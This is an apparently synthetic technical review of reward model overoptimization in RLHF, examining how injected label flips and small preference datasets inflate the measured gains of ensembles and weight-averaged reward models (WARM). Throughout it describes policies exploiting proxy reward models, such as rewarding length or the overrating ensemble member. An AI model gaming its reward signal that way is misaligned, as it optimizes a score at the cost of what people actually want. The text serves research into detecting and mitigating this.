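# Injected Label Noise, Small Preference Datasets and the Measured Gains of Fixes for Reward Model Overoptimization

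## How are fixes for reward model overoptimization tested?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response to a prompt a single score. The language model then trains to get high scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so if training pushes the language model hard enough towards high scores, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called reward model overoptimization. Most of the evidence for fixes comes from simulated experiments, in which the experimenters decide how many comparisons the reward model trains on and how many of those comparisons are wrong. Both decisions can change how large a fix's benefit looks.

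### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 pairs by asking paid labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They built the reward model from a language model that already wrote summaries, adding an output layer that produces one number, r(x, y).

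The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. It puts the probability that a person prefers y_c at σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the two labels raises the loss to 2.13 for the same scores, and training then pushes both scores in the wrong direction. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is a problem when people quote gains as percentages.

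### Optimizing against the reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample n responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization. To put a number on it, researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy (the language model together with any selection step) has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n they usually compute it as

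KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence can never exceed log 2, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when every single response is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is a fair description of long free-form text and a poor one of short answers.

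The other common method is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the language model's parameters in small steps to raise the reward. Experimenters normally subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity PPO maximizes is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π_init the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

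Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization in human evaluations. They trained policies at a range of penalty strengths and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### The gold reward model setup

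Asking people to judge every policy at every strength of optimization is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model, and nearly all later tests of fixes follow their design. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the truth. A policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the response with the higher gold score became the chosen one. That gave 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO. The gold model scored the results but played no part in the optimization, so the experimenters could see the proxy score diverge from the "true" score.

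The labels had no added noise, so the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold score, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues had also tried sampling the labels, but dropped this because the results were noisier.

Overoptimization appeared anyway. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

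and under reinforcement learning R(d) = d(α − β log d). Here α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength above) that depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. The best-of-n curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They reason that if the proxy score differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but more slowly. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve rather than producing a better one, though they warn that this result may be sensitive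 to hyperparameters.

The experiment can't capture any gap between the labels and what people actually want, whatever settings are chosen, because the gold model defines the truth. Gao and colleagues add that results might not transfer because reward models correlate substantially with one another.

The fixes fall into three families. Prediction ensembles combine the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, take the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes one such method, WARM, in its comparison and merges six models for it. Regularizers add a term to the training loss of a single reward model. Yang, Ding and colleagues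 (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, train the model to keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score.

### Flip rate and dataset size

Anyone who reuses the gold setup has to decide whether to corrupt the labels and how many pairs to train on.

Experimenters usually corrupt the labels with uniform random flips, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) covers flip rates from 0% to 50%, at which point the labels carry no information. Below 50%, each label is still more likely to be correct than incorrect, so a reward model with unlimited data could recover the gold ranking, but one with limited data may not.

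Dataset size matters a good deal by itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. Later tests mostly use fewer pairs than the 90,000 Gao and colleagues used. Coste and colleagues work with 46,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues measure the accuracy of their reward models after training on 400,000 and on 40,000 pairs, but use 20,000 for their overoptimization experiments. They say their regularizer protects more against overfitting when the dataset is small or includes erroneous pairs.

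### Why experimenters flip labels

Coste and colleagues kept a clean version of their dataset and made a second one with 25% of the labels flipped. They say they did this for realism, because noise-free gold labels don't reflect how often human annotators disagree. They read earlier work as showing disagreement in about a quarter of cases or more.

They also had a practical reason for flipping labels. In an appendix figure caption, they report that without flips, overoptimization was difficult to observe at the values of n they could run. This is plausible, since they sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,000 prompts and corresponds to a KL of 8.4 nats, or d ≈ 2.9. If a reward model's gold curve peaked at d = 3.5, the gold score would rise over that whole range, and reaching the peak would take some 570,000 samples per prompt. Flips move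 the peak to a smaller d, where it can be observed with fewer samples.

In support, Coste and colleagues cite an ablation by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. Dubois and colleagues prompted three OpenAI models in 13 different ways to get a varied pool of annotators. They then replaced half of the pool's answers with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of the labels to the wrong answer. For the ablation, they trained reward models on labels from the whole pool or from a single GPT-4 prompt, with and without the flips, and ran best-of-n against each. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n in both cases, and flips accounted for most of the overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues also compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. They chose 25% because it was the smallest of these that induced overoptimization,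 so the figure is not a measured rate of human error.

Some evidence does support using noisy labels to make tests more realistic, though. When Dubois and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs with human labels, win rates rose and then fell, much as they did in the noisy simulator. With clean GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-n with 1,024 samples looked far better than PPO, which the human data contradicted. A test with clean labels would therefore have missed a failure that occurs with human labels. The experiment can't establish that random error causes this failure, because nobody could remove the noise from the human labels, as Dubois and colleagues did with their simulated annotators. They only hypothesized that annotator variability explains part of the effect.

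Noisy training also seems to produce worse policies. In human comparisons against Davinci003, an OpenAI model that served as the common opponent, a PPO policy from the noisy simulator won 43% of the time. The model it started from won 44%, and a PPO policy that had trained on clean GPT-4 labels won 50%. (The two simulators differ in their annotators as well as in the flips, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.)

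It seems reasonable to test a fix for overoptimization where overoptimization occurs, since the fix can't help much elsewhere. But the choice of flip rate partly determines how badly the unprotected reward model does, and the gain is measured against that baseline.

### Measuring a gain

A mitigation gain is a fix's improvement over a single ordinary reward model. Papers report it as an absolute difference in gold score, a percentage of the single model's gold score, or a win rate, and these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment.

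Suppose a fix adds 0.3 to the gold score. That is a 30% gain if the single model scores 1.0, but a 75% gain if flipped labels have lowered its score to 0.4. Coste and colleagues report best-of-n gains of about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. Readers can't tell from these percentages alone whether the ensemble added more or the baseline scored lower.

Percentage gains also depend on where zero is. Gao and colleagues shift their scores so that the starting policy averages 0, which makes a percentage gain a share of the improvement over that policy. If they had set the starting policy's average to 1, the step from 1.0 to 1.3 would have been from 2.0 to 2.3, a gain of 15% rather than 30%. Such a shift doesn't change absolute differences, but they are in the units of one particular gold model, so comparing them across papers requires a common scale.

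A win rate avoids both problems by counting the share of prompts on which one policy's response beats another's, but it doesn't measure the size of each win. A fix that is better by 0.01 on nine prompts in ten and worse by 1.0 on the tenth has a win rate of 90% but a lower average score. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Coste and colleagues compare each ensemble directly with the single reward models, while Dubois and colleagues compare every method with Davinci003, so the gain is the difference between two win rates. Win rates can also have a ceiling. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-n can beat the starting policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4, when judged by the same reward used to select the responses.

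All three measures depend on when the experimenter stops optimizing. For example, if a single model's gold score peaks at 1.0 and then drops to 0.4, while an ensemble's climbs to 1.3 and stays there, the ensemble's gain is 0.3 measured between peaks and 0.9 measured between end points. The end-point comparison is fair if developers can't tell when to stop. If they can check against fresh human judgments and stop near the peak, they could get much of that 0.9 without the fix.

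A fix's measured gain is inflated if it is larger than the gain would be with human labels in the quantities that developers actually collect. A gain that shrinks when the injected label flips are removed is therefore not necessarily inflated. If human labels contain errors that act like random flips at the same rate, the test with flips gives the right figure and the test without them understates it. If human errors are rarer, or of a kind that averaging does not remove, the test with flips overstates the gain.

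## How much more do ensembles gain when labels are flipped?

Coste and colleagues ran the same tests on a clean and a corrupted copy of one dataset, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on how label flips affect the gains from ensembles. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best-of-n gain more than doubles as a percentage of gold score but hardly changes as a win rate.

### The design

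AlpacaFarm's developers trained the gold reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, on human preferences. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Coste and colleagues made the proxies from three Pythia models no larger than the policy, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with an output that gives a score. The resulting proxies have 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons use the 44-million-parameter proxy.

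The training pairs come from 46,000 prompts, and a supplementary test raises the flip rate from 25% to 35%.

Each ensemble has five members, trained on the same pairs with the same settings. They differ only in random seed, which determines the starting values of the score output and the order of the training pairs. Coste and colleagues did not divide the data among the members, because reward models trained on less data did worse. In the noisy condition, all five members therefore learn from the same wrong labels, and combining them can only remove errors that depend on the seed.

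The baseline is the average result of optimizing against each of the five members separately. This is a fair comparison in one important respect: the ensemble contains no better reward model than the baseline does, so any gain comes from combining the scores. (It does cost five times as much reward model training.)

### Three ways to combine the scores

Write R_i(x, y) for the score that member i gives to response y, with k members in all. Mean scoring uses

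R_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σ R_i(x, y).

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score,

R_worst(x, y) = min_i R_i(x, y).

Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement, namely the variance of the members' scores multiplied by a constant λ:

R_uncertainty(x, y) = R_mean(x, y) − λ (1/k) Σ (R_i(x, y) − R_mean(x, y))².

Suppose four members give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. Its mean score is 3, its worst-case score is 2, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1, since the variance is 4. A second response that gets 2.5 from every member scores 2.5 under all three rules. Mean scoring therefore ranks the first response higher because of one member's high score, while the other two rules rank the second higher.

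Coste and colleagues call worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring conservative for this reason, but they don't use the term for averaging the members' scores. They found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved results noticeably, and adding a fifth helped little.

### Best-of-n results

At n = 12,500, ensembles gained up to about 30% over the single-model average with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. Mean scoring led to overoptimization only with flipped labels, and neither conservative rule led to it in either condition.

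Even in the clean condition, some of the five single reward models overoptimized and others did not. The one with the highest validation loss did not, so a developer who kept the model with the lowest validation loss could easily have kept one that overoptimized. Some of the ensembles' gain in the clean condition is therefore probably protection against an unlucky seed, which is unrelated to label noise.

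At a flip rate of 35%, the ensembles still improved performance and reduced overoptimization. Coste and colleagues show this with curves and give no percentage to compare with the 30% and 75% figures.

### Reinforcement learning results

With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

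The twentyfold difference comes from the noisy condition and describes the penalty needed to stop the gold score from falling, which isn't the same as the penalty that gives the best policy. When Coste and colleagues chose the penalty that gave each method its highest final gold score, they chose 0.01 for the single models too, with and without flips. So a single model with a light penalty overoptimized and still finished ahead of one with a heavy penalty. Only mean scoring had a different best penalty when labels were flipped, rising from 0.01 to 0.1. This fits the best-of-n result, where mean scoring was also the rule that suffered from noise.

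Coste and colleagues also extended the noisy PPO runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, with the penalty at 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best throughout. This stability would help a developer who can't tell when to stop training, whatever the size of the gain at any one step.

### Disagreement among the members

If flips make reward models depend more on their random seed, the members of an ensemble should disagree more. Coste and colleagues found this when they measured the variance of the members' scores during PPO. The variance started small with clean labels and much higher with flipped ones. Under mean scoring, it then almost tripled over training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with flipped labels. Under uncertainty-weighted scoring, it rose only slightly with clean labels and by about 20% with flipped labels.

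Flipping labels raised the level of disagreement among ensemble members, but under mean scoring it grew by about the same proportion with flipped labels as with clean ones. Coste and colleagues take this growth as a hint that a policy trained on the mean learns to exploit whichever member overrates its responses. If they are right, this exploitation also happens with clean labels.

Disagreement is an incomplete measure of error, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is specific to the member. If these parts are independent and the members score on a common scale, then

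variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

expected disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) Var(u).

In a five-member ensemble, the member-specific error left in the mean score has a quarter of the variance of the members' disagreement. Error that all members share doesn't appear in the disagreement, and Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't be recovered from the members' scores without an outside measure of quality.

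The higher variance under flips therefore suggests that the ensemble had more error it could remove, which is a reason to expect a larger gain. The variance is not evidence of how much error remained, because the five models learned from the same 11,500 or so wrong labels and may well have made some of the same mistakes.

### The win rates

In an appendix, Coste and colleagues report how often each ensemble beats the single models on gold score, averaged over the five single models. These are the win rates for the 44-million-parameter proxies, in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five opponents:

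| Method and labels | Mean scoring | Worst-case scoring | Uncertainty-weighted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, clean | 54.9 ± 0.9 | 57.1 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
| Best-of-n, 25% flipped | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 58.2 ± 1.0 |
| PPO, clean | 58.1 ± 3.3 | 59.4 ± 3.3 | 60.2 ± 3.4 |
| PPO, 25% flipped | 60.2 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 2.9 | 63.0 ± 3.1 |

With uncertainty-weighted scoring, flipping a quarter of the labels raises the best-of-n win rate by 1 point and the PPO win rate by 2.8 points. The spreads overlap in both cases, and in every other comparison except mean scoring in best-of-n.

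All six win rates rise, by 1.0 to 2.9 points, so a small real increase seems likely. But the six comparisons share many of the same reward models, so they aren't independent. The standard deviations are also of limited help, because they describe how much the opponents differ from one another. Each condition has only one ensemble of this size, and a second one trained with new seeds might have had win rates a point or two higher or lower.

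In best-of-n, mean scoring gained the most from flips even though it was the only rule that overoptimized there. The gain is a win rate against single models, and the flips hurt those models even more.

### How much of the jump comes from a weaker baseline?

Let S₀ be the single models' final gold score with clean labels and S₁ their score with flipped ones. The two best-of-n gains are then about 0.30 S₀ and 0.75 S₁. The percentage gain grew by a factor of 2.5, and that factor is the product of two others:

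2.5 = (absolute gain with flips / absolute gain without) × (S₀ / S₁).

The first factor is the extra improvement that the ensemble brings under noise. The second is the fall in the baseline.

Coste and colleagues plot the gold scores without listing them, but one mild assumption limits how much the scores could have changed. Flipping labels at random should not make the best ensemble better than it was with clean labels. If so, 1.75 S₁ is at most 1.30 S₀, where S₀ and S₁ are the single models' gold scores with clean and flipped labels, and S₁ is at most 0.74 S₀. On these figures, the flips lowered the single models' gold score by at least 26%, and the ensemble's absolute gain grew by at most 86%, well short of the 150% that the rise from 30% to 75% might suggest.

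The win rates give a rough guess of how far below that limit the true value is. Suppose the difference in gold score between the ensemble's response and the single model's is normally distributed across prompts, with mean m and standard deviation s. The win rate is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A win rate of 57.2% corresponds to m/s = 0.18 and one of 58.2% to 0.21, an increase of about 14% when calculated from the unrounded values. If s was the same in both conditions, the absolute gain also grew by 14%, and the single models' score fell to 46% of its clean value. Nearly all of the increase from 30% to 75% would then come from the weaker baseline.

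The assumption about s is shaky. Members disagree more when labels are flipped, so the responses that different reward models select probably also differ more in quality, which would increase both s and the absolute gain. Flips may also have made the single models' failures worse without making them much more common, which a win rate would not show. An increase in the absolute gain of between 14% and 86% seems a reasonable guess, but the percentages behind it are rounded and are the upper ends of ranges, possibly from different scoring rules.

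Both percentages also compare scores at n = 12,500. By that point, the score of a single model trained on flipped labels has already peaked and declined, so part of the ensemble's gain with flipped labels reflects that decline.

The 75% figure would still be right for labels that really contained that many random errors, but Coste and colleagues' case for ensembles doesn't depend on it. They conclude that conservative ensembles help both with and without label noise. The clean-label results support this, with a gain of up to 30% in best-of-n and win rates of 57% and 60% for uncertainty-weighted scoring.

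### Larger reward models

The small change in win rates was measured at one reward model size, and win rates can vary considerably with size. With 25% of labels flipped, uncertainty-weighted scoring won 61.3% of best-of-n comparisons with proxies of 7 million parameters, 58.2% with 44 million and 73.8% with 1.3 billion. Mean scoring won 72.3% at the largest size. The PPO results varied less. Uncertainty-weighted scoring won 63.1% with the largest proxies, almost the same as with the 44-million-parameter ones. Mean scoring won 50.8% with the smallest proxies, which is no real advantage.

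The best-of-n figure of 73.8% is the largest ensemble advantage among these win rates, but it has no clean-label counterpart because Coste and colleagues calculated win rates for the smallest and largest proxies only with flipped labels. A large model may memorize more of the wrong labels over five passes through the data, with the seed partly determining which ones. In that case, noise would matter much more at 1.3 billion parameters than at 44 million. But it's also possible that large ensembles do this well on clean labels. The most useful missing number in the experiment is probably the same win rate for clean-label runs at 1.3 billion parameters, which would settle the question.

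### Later experiments

Several groups have since tested ensembles in similar settings without varying the noise, and their results are mixed. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter proxies on the same family of prompts and took the lowest of three scores. The ensemble did better than ordinary PPO, which overoptimized. A smaller version, with one shared network and three score outputs, reached a gold score similar to that of three full models.

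*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues and took its labels directly from that model. Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times, collecting preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds gave no significant improvement over using the latest one alone. Clean labels may not be the reason, because the reward models had trained on responses from different policies, and the earlier ones had never seen the kind of text that later policies wrote. Averaging the latest model with three whose training was less relevant is a harder test than averaging five equally well-trained models. Wolf and colleagues also found that mean and worst-case ensembles benefited most when the proxies' base model grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters,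 so size mattered here too, even without injected flips.

Worst-case scoring is also less reliable than the original results suggest. In a test on 20,000 relabelled AlpacaFarm pairs in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), both worst-case scoring and ordinary PPO overoptimized. The paper attributes the early onset of overoptimization to the small dataset, which made the proxy less accurate. Worst-case scoring was a competitor to the paper's own method, so its settings may not have been the most favourable.

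The closest thing to a replication that varies the noise is *Reusing Embeddings*, by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025). To make many runs practical, they used an existing language model to convert each response into a fixed list of numbers, then trained small reward models on those lists instead of fine-tuning language models. The reward models were either decision trees or small neural networks, and each ensemble averaged ten of them. They tested error rates of about 5%, 30%, 40% and 45%, with between 500 and 10,000 labelled pairs, on two tasks and on responses from three language models. Repeating everything five times, they trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in less than a day without a graphics processor.

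The ensembles improved results significantly overall, but the benefit shrank when the error rate fell to about 5%. This trend matches the direction of Coste and colleagues' percentages, and it held with different data, different reward models and many more runs. The same doubt applies here too, because single reward models have the most room for improvement where the labels are worst.

Sun and colleagues made errors more likely when two responses had similar gold scores, whereas Coste and colleagues flipped labels uniformly at random and so were just as likely to flip a pair in which one response was far better. Mislabeling a near-tie harms a reward model much less than reversing an obvious choice, so Sun and colleagues' 30% error rate is probably a milder condition than Coste and colleagues' 25% flip rate.

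## Does weight averaging depend on corrupted labels?

Weight averaging helps with both clean and corrupted labels, but its best-of-n gain is considerably larger when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*. They trained reward models on labels from three sources and scored the best-of-n results with the same model each time, so the gains are all in the same units.

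### How WARM works

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. Ramé and colleagues start with a pre-trained language model and train it to write summaries. They add an output layer that turns the model's internal features into a score, and train that layer by itself first. From there they fine-tune M reward models on the same preference pairs. The runs see the pairs in different orders and use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off a random share of units during training). They can also start from different checkpoints of the summarization training. The last step is to average the parameters φ_1, ..., φ_M of the finished models:

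φ_WARM = (1/M) Σ φ_i.

This takes M training runs, as an ensemble does, but leaves only one model to score each response.

With clean labels, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on test pairs, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. Their main baseline is the top-ranked model. This is stricter than Coste and colleagues' baseline, the average result of the individual ensemble members.

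The task is summarizing Reddit posts, using summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the preference labels in place of people. It also compared pairs of finished summaries to produce the win rates. A smaller model, the control reward model, gave each summary a score called the control reward. A gold reward model would both score summaries and label the preference data, but in the main experiments the control reward model only scored them. According to Ramé's slides on WARM, the labeller has 340 billion parameters, the policy 8 billion and each reward model 1 billion.

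### Why shared pre-training makes averaging possible

Averaging the parameters of two networks trained separately from scratch usually doesn't work. Many arrangements of a network's parameters produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Two separately trained networks may therefore hold the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features.

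Fine-tuning from a common pre-trained model avoids this, because it moves the parameters only a short distance and each one keeps roughly the same role in every run. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For two fine-tuned reward models and any λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)φ_1 + λφ_2) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ_1) + λ Acc(φ_2),

where Acc is the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly. A blend of the two models is at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies.

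Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs of summaries. PaLM models wrote these summaries, whereas variants of GPT-3 wrote the training summaries. The conference version of the paper adds a test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where they found the same property. That test covers only the reward models' accuracy, not best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

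When the fine-tuned models have similar weights, the averaged model's score is almost the same as the average of the models' scores. The first-order differences cancel, leaving a gap that depends on the square of the distance between the models. With clean labels, the averaged model and a prediction ensemble of the same two models had nearly identical accuracy on the out-of-distribution pairs. So to a first approximation, WARM is an ensemble that takes less compute to run, and it should help wherever an ensemble helps.

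### The test with swapped labels

To find out where weight averaging and prediction ensembling differ, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, trained pairs of reward models on the corrupted data, and compared each pair's weight average with its prediction ensemble. They measured accuracy separately on the training preference pairs with swapped labels, those with unswapped labels, held-out preference pairs from the same distribution, and the out-of-distribution preference pairs.

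On the swapped pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. The models in the main figure agreed with the wrong label on roughly 45% to 49% of these pairs. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so a model that had never seen the swapped pairs would have agreed with the wrong label on about 23% of them. The reward models had evidently memorized many of the swaps. Averaging their weights lowered agreement with the wrong labels by up to about 6 percentage points compared with the ensemble, depending on the pair of models, which left most of the memorization in place.

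The averaged model also fit the unswapped training pairs slightly less well than the ensemble did. On held-out pairs, it was about as accurate as the ensemble or slightly better. On out-of-distribution pairs, it was more accurate, but by well under one percentage point in the main figure. The swaps had a much larger effect, lowering out-of-distribution accuracy from about 76% to about 71%.

Ramé and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles fail to improve robustness to label noise seems too strong. Their test shows that an ensemble still reproduces wrong labels its members memorized, but a policy writes new responses, and averaging can improve the scores of those without undoing any memorization. Coste and colleagues' ensembles helped when the same share of labels was flipped. Ramé and colleagues also tested only two-model ensembles with mean scoring.

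### Why averaging weights suppresses rare features

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model. They adapted it from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers applied to unfamiliar data.

Suppose the inputs contain features z_1, ..., z_F, and each training run learns some of them. Let f_j be 1 if a run learns feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The network has two layers. The first passes on the features it has learned, and the second gives weight to those same features. For an input whose true label y is +1 or −1, the output of a single run is approximately

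r(x) ≈ y Σ f_j · f_j · |z_j|²,

with one factor f_j from each layer. Since f_j is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by itself changes nothing.

Now let p_j be the share of runs that learn feature j. An ensemble averages the outputs. The product f_j · f_j equals 1 in a share p_j of runs and 0 in the others, so its average is p_j. Weight averaging works on each layer separately before any multiplication takes place. The average of f_j is p_j in the first layer and p_j in the second, and the merged network multiplies them:

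ensemble: y Σ p_j |z_j|²

averaged weights: y Σ p_j² |z_j|².

A feature that 20% of runs learn has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble but only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the averaged model. A feature that every run learns has a weight of 1 under both methods, so it counts 5 times as much as the rarer feature in the ensemble and 25 times as much in the averaged model.

If memorizing a swapped label relies on features that differ from run to run, averaging the weights will weaken the memorization. It will also weaken useful features that only a few runs find, which would explain why the averaged model also fits the correct training labels slightly less well.

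These formulas apply to an unlimited number of runs. With M runs, the expected weight of a feature in the averaged model is p² + p(1 − p)/M. For p = 0.2, that is 0.12 with two models and about 0.07 with six. Averaging two models gives half of the possible reduction and averaging six gives five sixths, so the tests on pairs of models probably understate how much a larger average can reduce the effect of memorized labels.

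The derivation rests on several other simplifications:

- The features are orthogonal, so none of them overlaps with another.
- Each input is a concatenation of all the features, with very little noise.
- A run either learns a feature completely or not at all.
- The second layer is the best possible fit to unlimited training data.

The last assumption, unlimited data, fits poorly with an account of memorization, because with unlimited data and a 25% flip rate there would be no reason to memorize individual errors. The step from swapped labels to rare features is also an informal argument, not part of the proof. Ramé and colleagues note that the same reasoning gives p to the power L in a network with L layers. In a 20-layer network, a feature that 90% of runs learn would then keep only 12% of its weight, which is hard to reconcile with how well averaged models perform. The formula is therefore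 better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The derivation doesn't require wrong labels, however. Runs can learn different unreliable features from clean data. Lin and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that distinguish dogs, cows and camels. All the dogs in the training data are black and stand on a floor, so one classifier relies partly on the background and the other partly on fur colour. Given a brown dog on grass, the first gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly favour dog. A policy under optimization keeps producing text unlike the training data, so reward models can make this kind of mistake whatever the flip rate.

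### Best-of-n gains with three sources of labels

Ramé and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 prompts, using a policy built on T5, an older Google language model. They did this with clean labels from PaLM-L and again with 25% of the labels swapped. In a third version, which follows Gao and colleagues' gold reward model setup, the control reward model both wrote the labels and scored the results.

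The table gives the largest gain of the WARM model over the best-ranked single model. The gains are approximate readings of plotted curves.

| Source of the labels | Labels that contradict the control reward model | Best-of-n gain in control reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control reward model | 0% | about 0.13 |
| PaLM-L, clean | about 20% | about 0.35 |
| PaLM-L, 25% swapped | about 35% | about 0.6 |

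The middle column is an estimate. The control reward model is 80.1% accurate on the out-of-distribution pairs, so it presumably disagrees with PaLM-L on about 20% of them. If the rate is the same on the training pairs, swapping a quarter of the labels at random raises the disagreement to 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%.

Swapping labels raised the gain by about 70%, which is within the rough range of 14% to 86% for Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Results were similar for a second policy, built on PaLM and limited to eight summaries per prompt, where the gain was about 0.14 with clean labels and about 0.25 with swapped ones.

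Well over half of the gain with swapped labels is therefore present with clean AI labels. But those labels are clean only in that nobody swapped any, and about a fifth of them are already wrong by the standard of the model that scores the results. The nearest equivalent to the clean condition in the ensemble experiment is the setup where the labels and the scores come from the same model, and there the gain shrinks to about 0.13.

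Disagreement may not explain the whole change from 0.13 to 0.35. Ramé and colleagues observed that using the control reward model's labels changed how much the fine-tuned models differed from one another, and they considered the AI labels more realistic. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be easier for a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate than a 340-billion-parameter one, which would leave less error for averaging to remove.

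The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In the clean T5 experiment, the single model that ranked second for accuracy did better in best-of-n than the one that ranked first, so the gain over the better of the two is smaller than 0.35. All of these gains are modest compared with the total effect of best-of-n. The control rewards range from about 3 to about 7, so a gain of 0.35 is 9% of that range and a gain of 0.6 is 15%.

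The win rates show the same pattern. With PaLM-L as the judge, summaries chosen by the six-model average beat those from the weakest alternative about 62% of the time with clean labels and about 70% with swapped ones. This increase of about 8 points is clearer than the 1 to 3 points that label flips added to the ensembles' win rates. With clean labels, best-of-n kept improving as n grew to 1,000, so the gain there came from better selection, not from preventing a late collapse.

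### Reinforcement learning with clean labels

WARM's best-known result, a win rate of 79.4%, comes from clean AI labels. Ramé and colleagues compared a policy trained for 3,500 steps using the average of six reward models with a policy trained for 3,000 steps using the best single model. The first policy was at its best step according to the control reward, so the figure doesn't depend on the single model's policy having collapsed.

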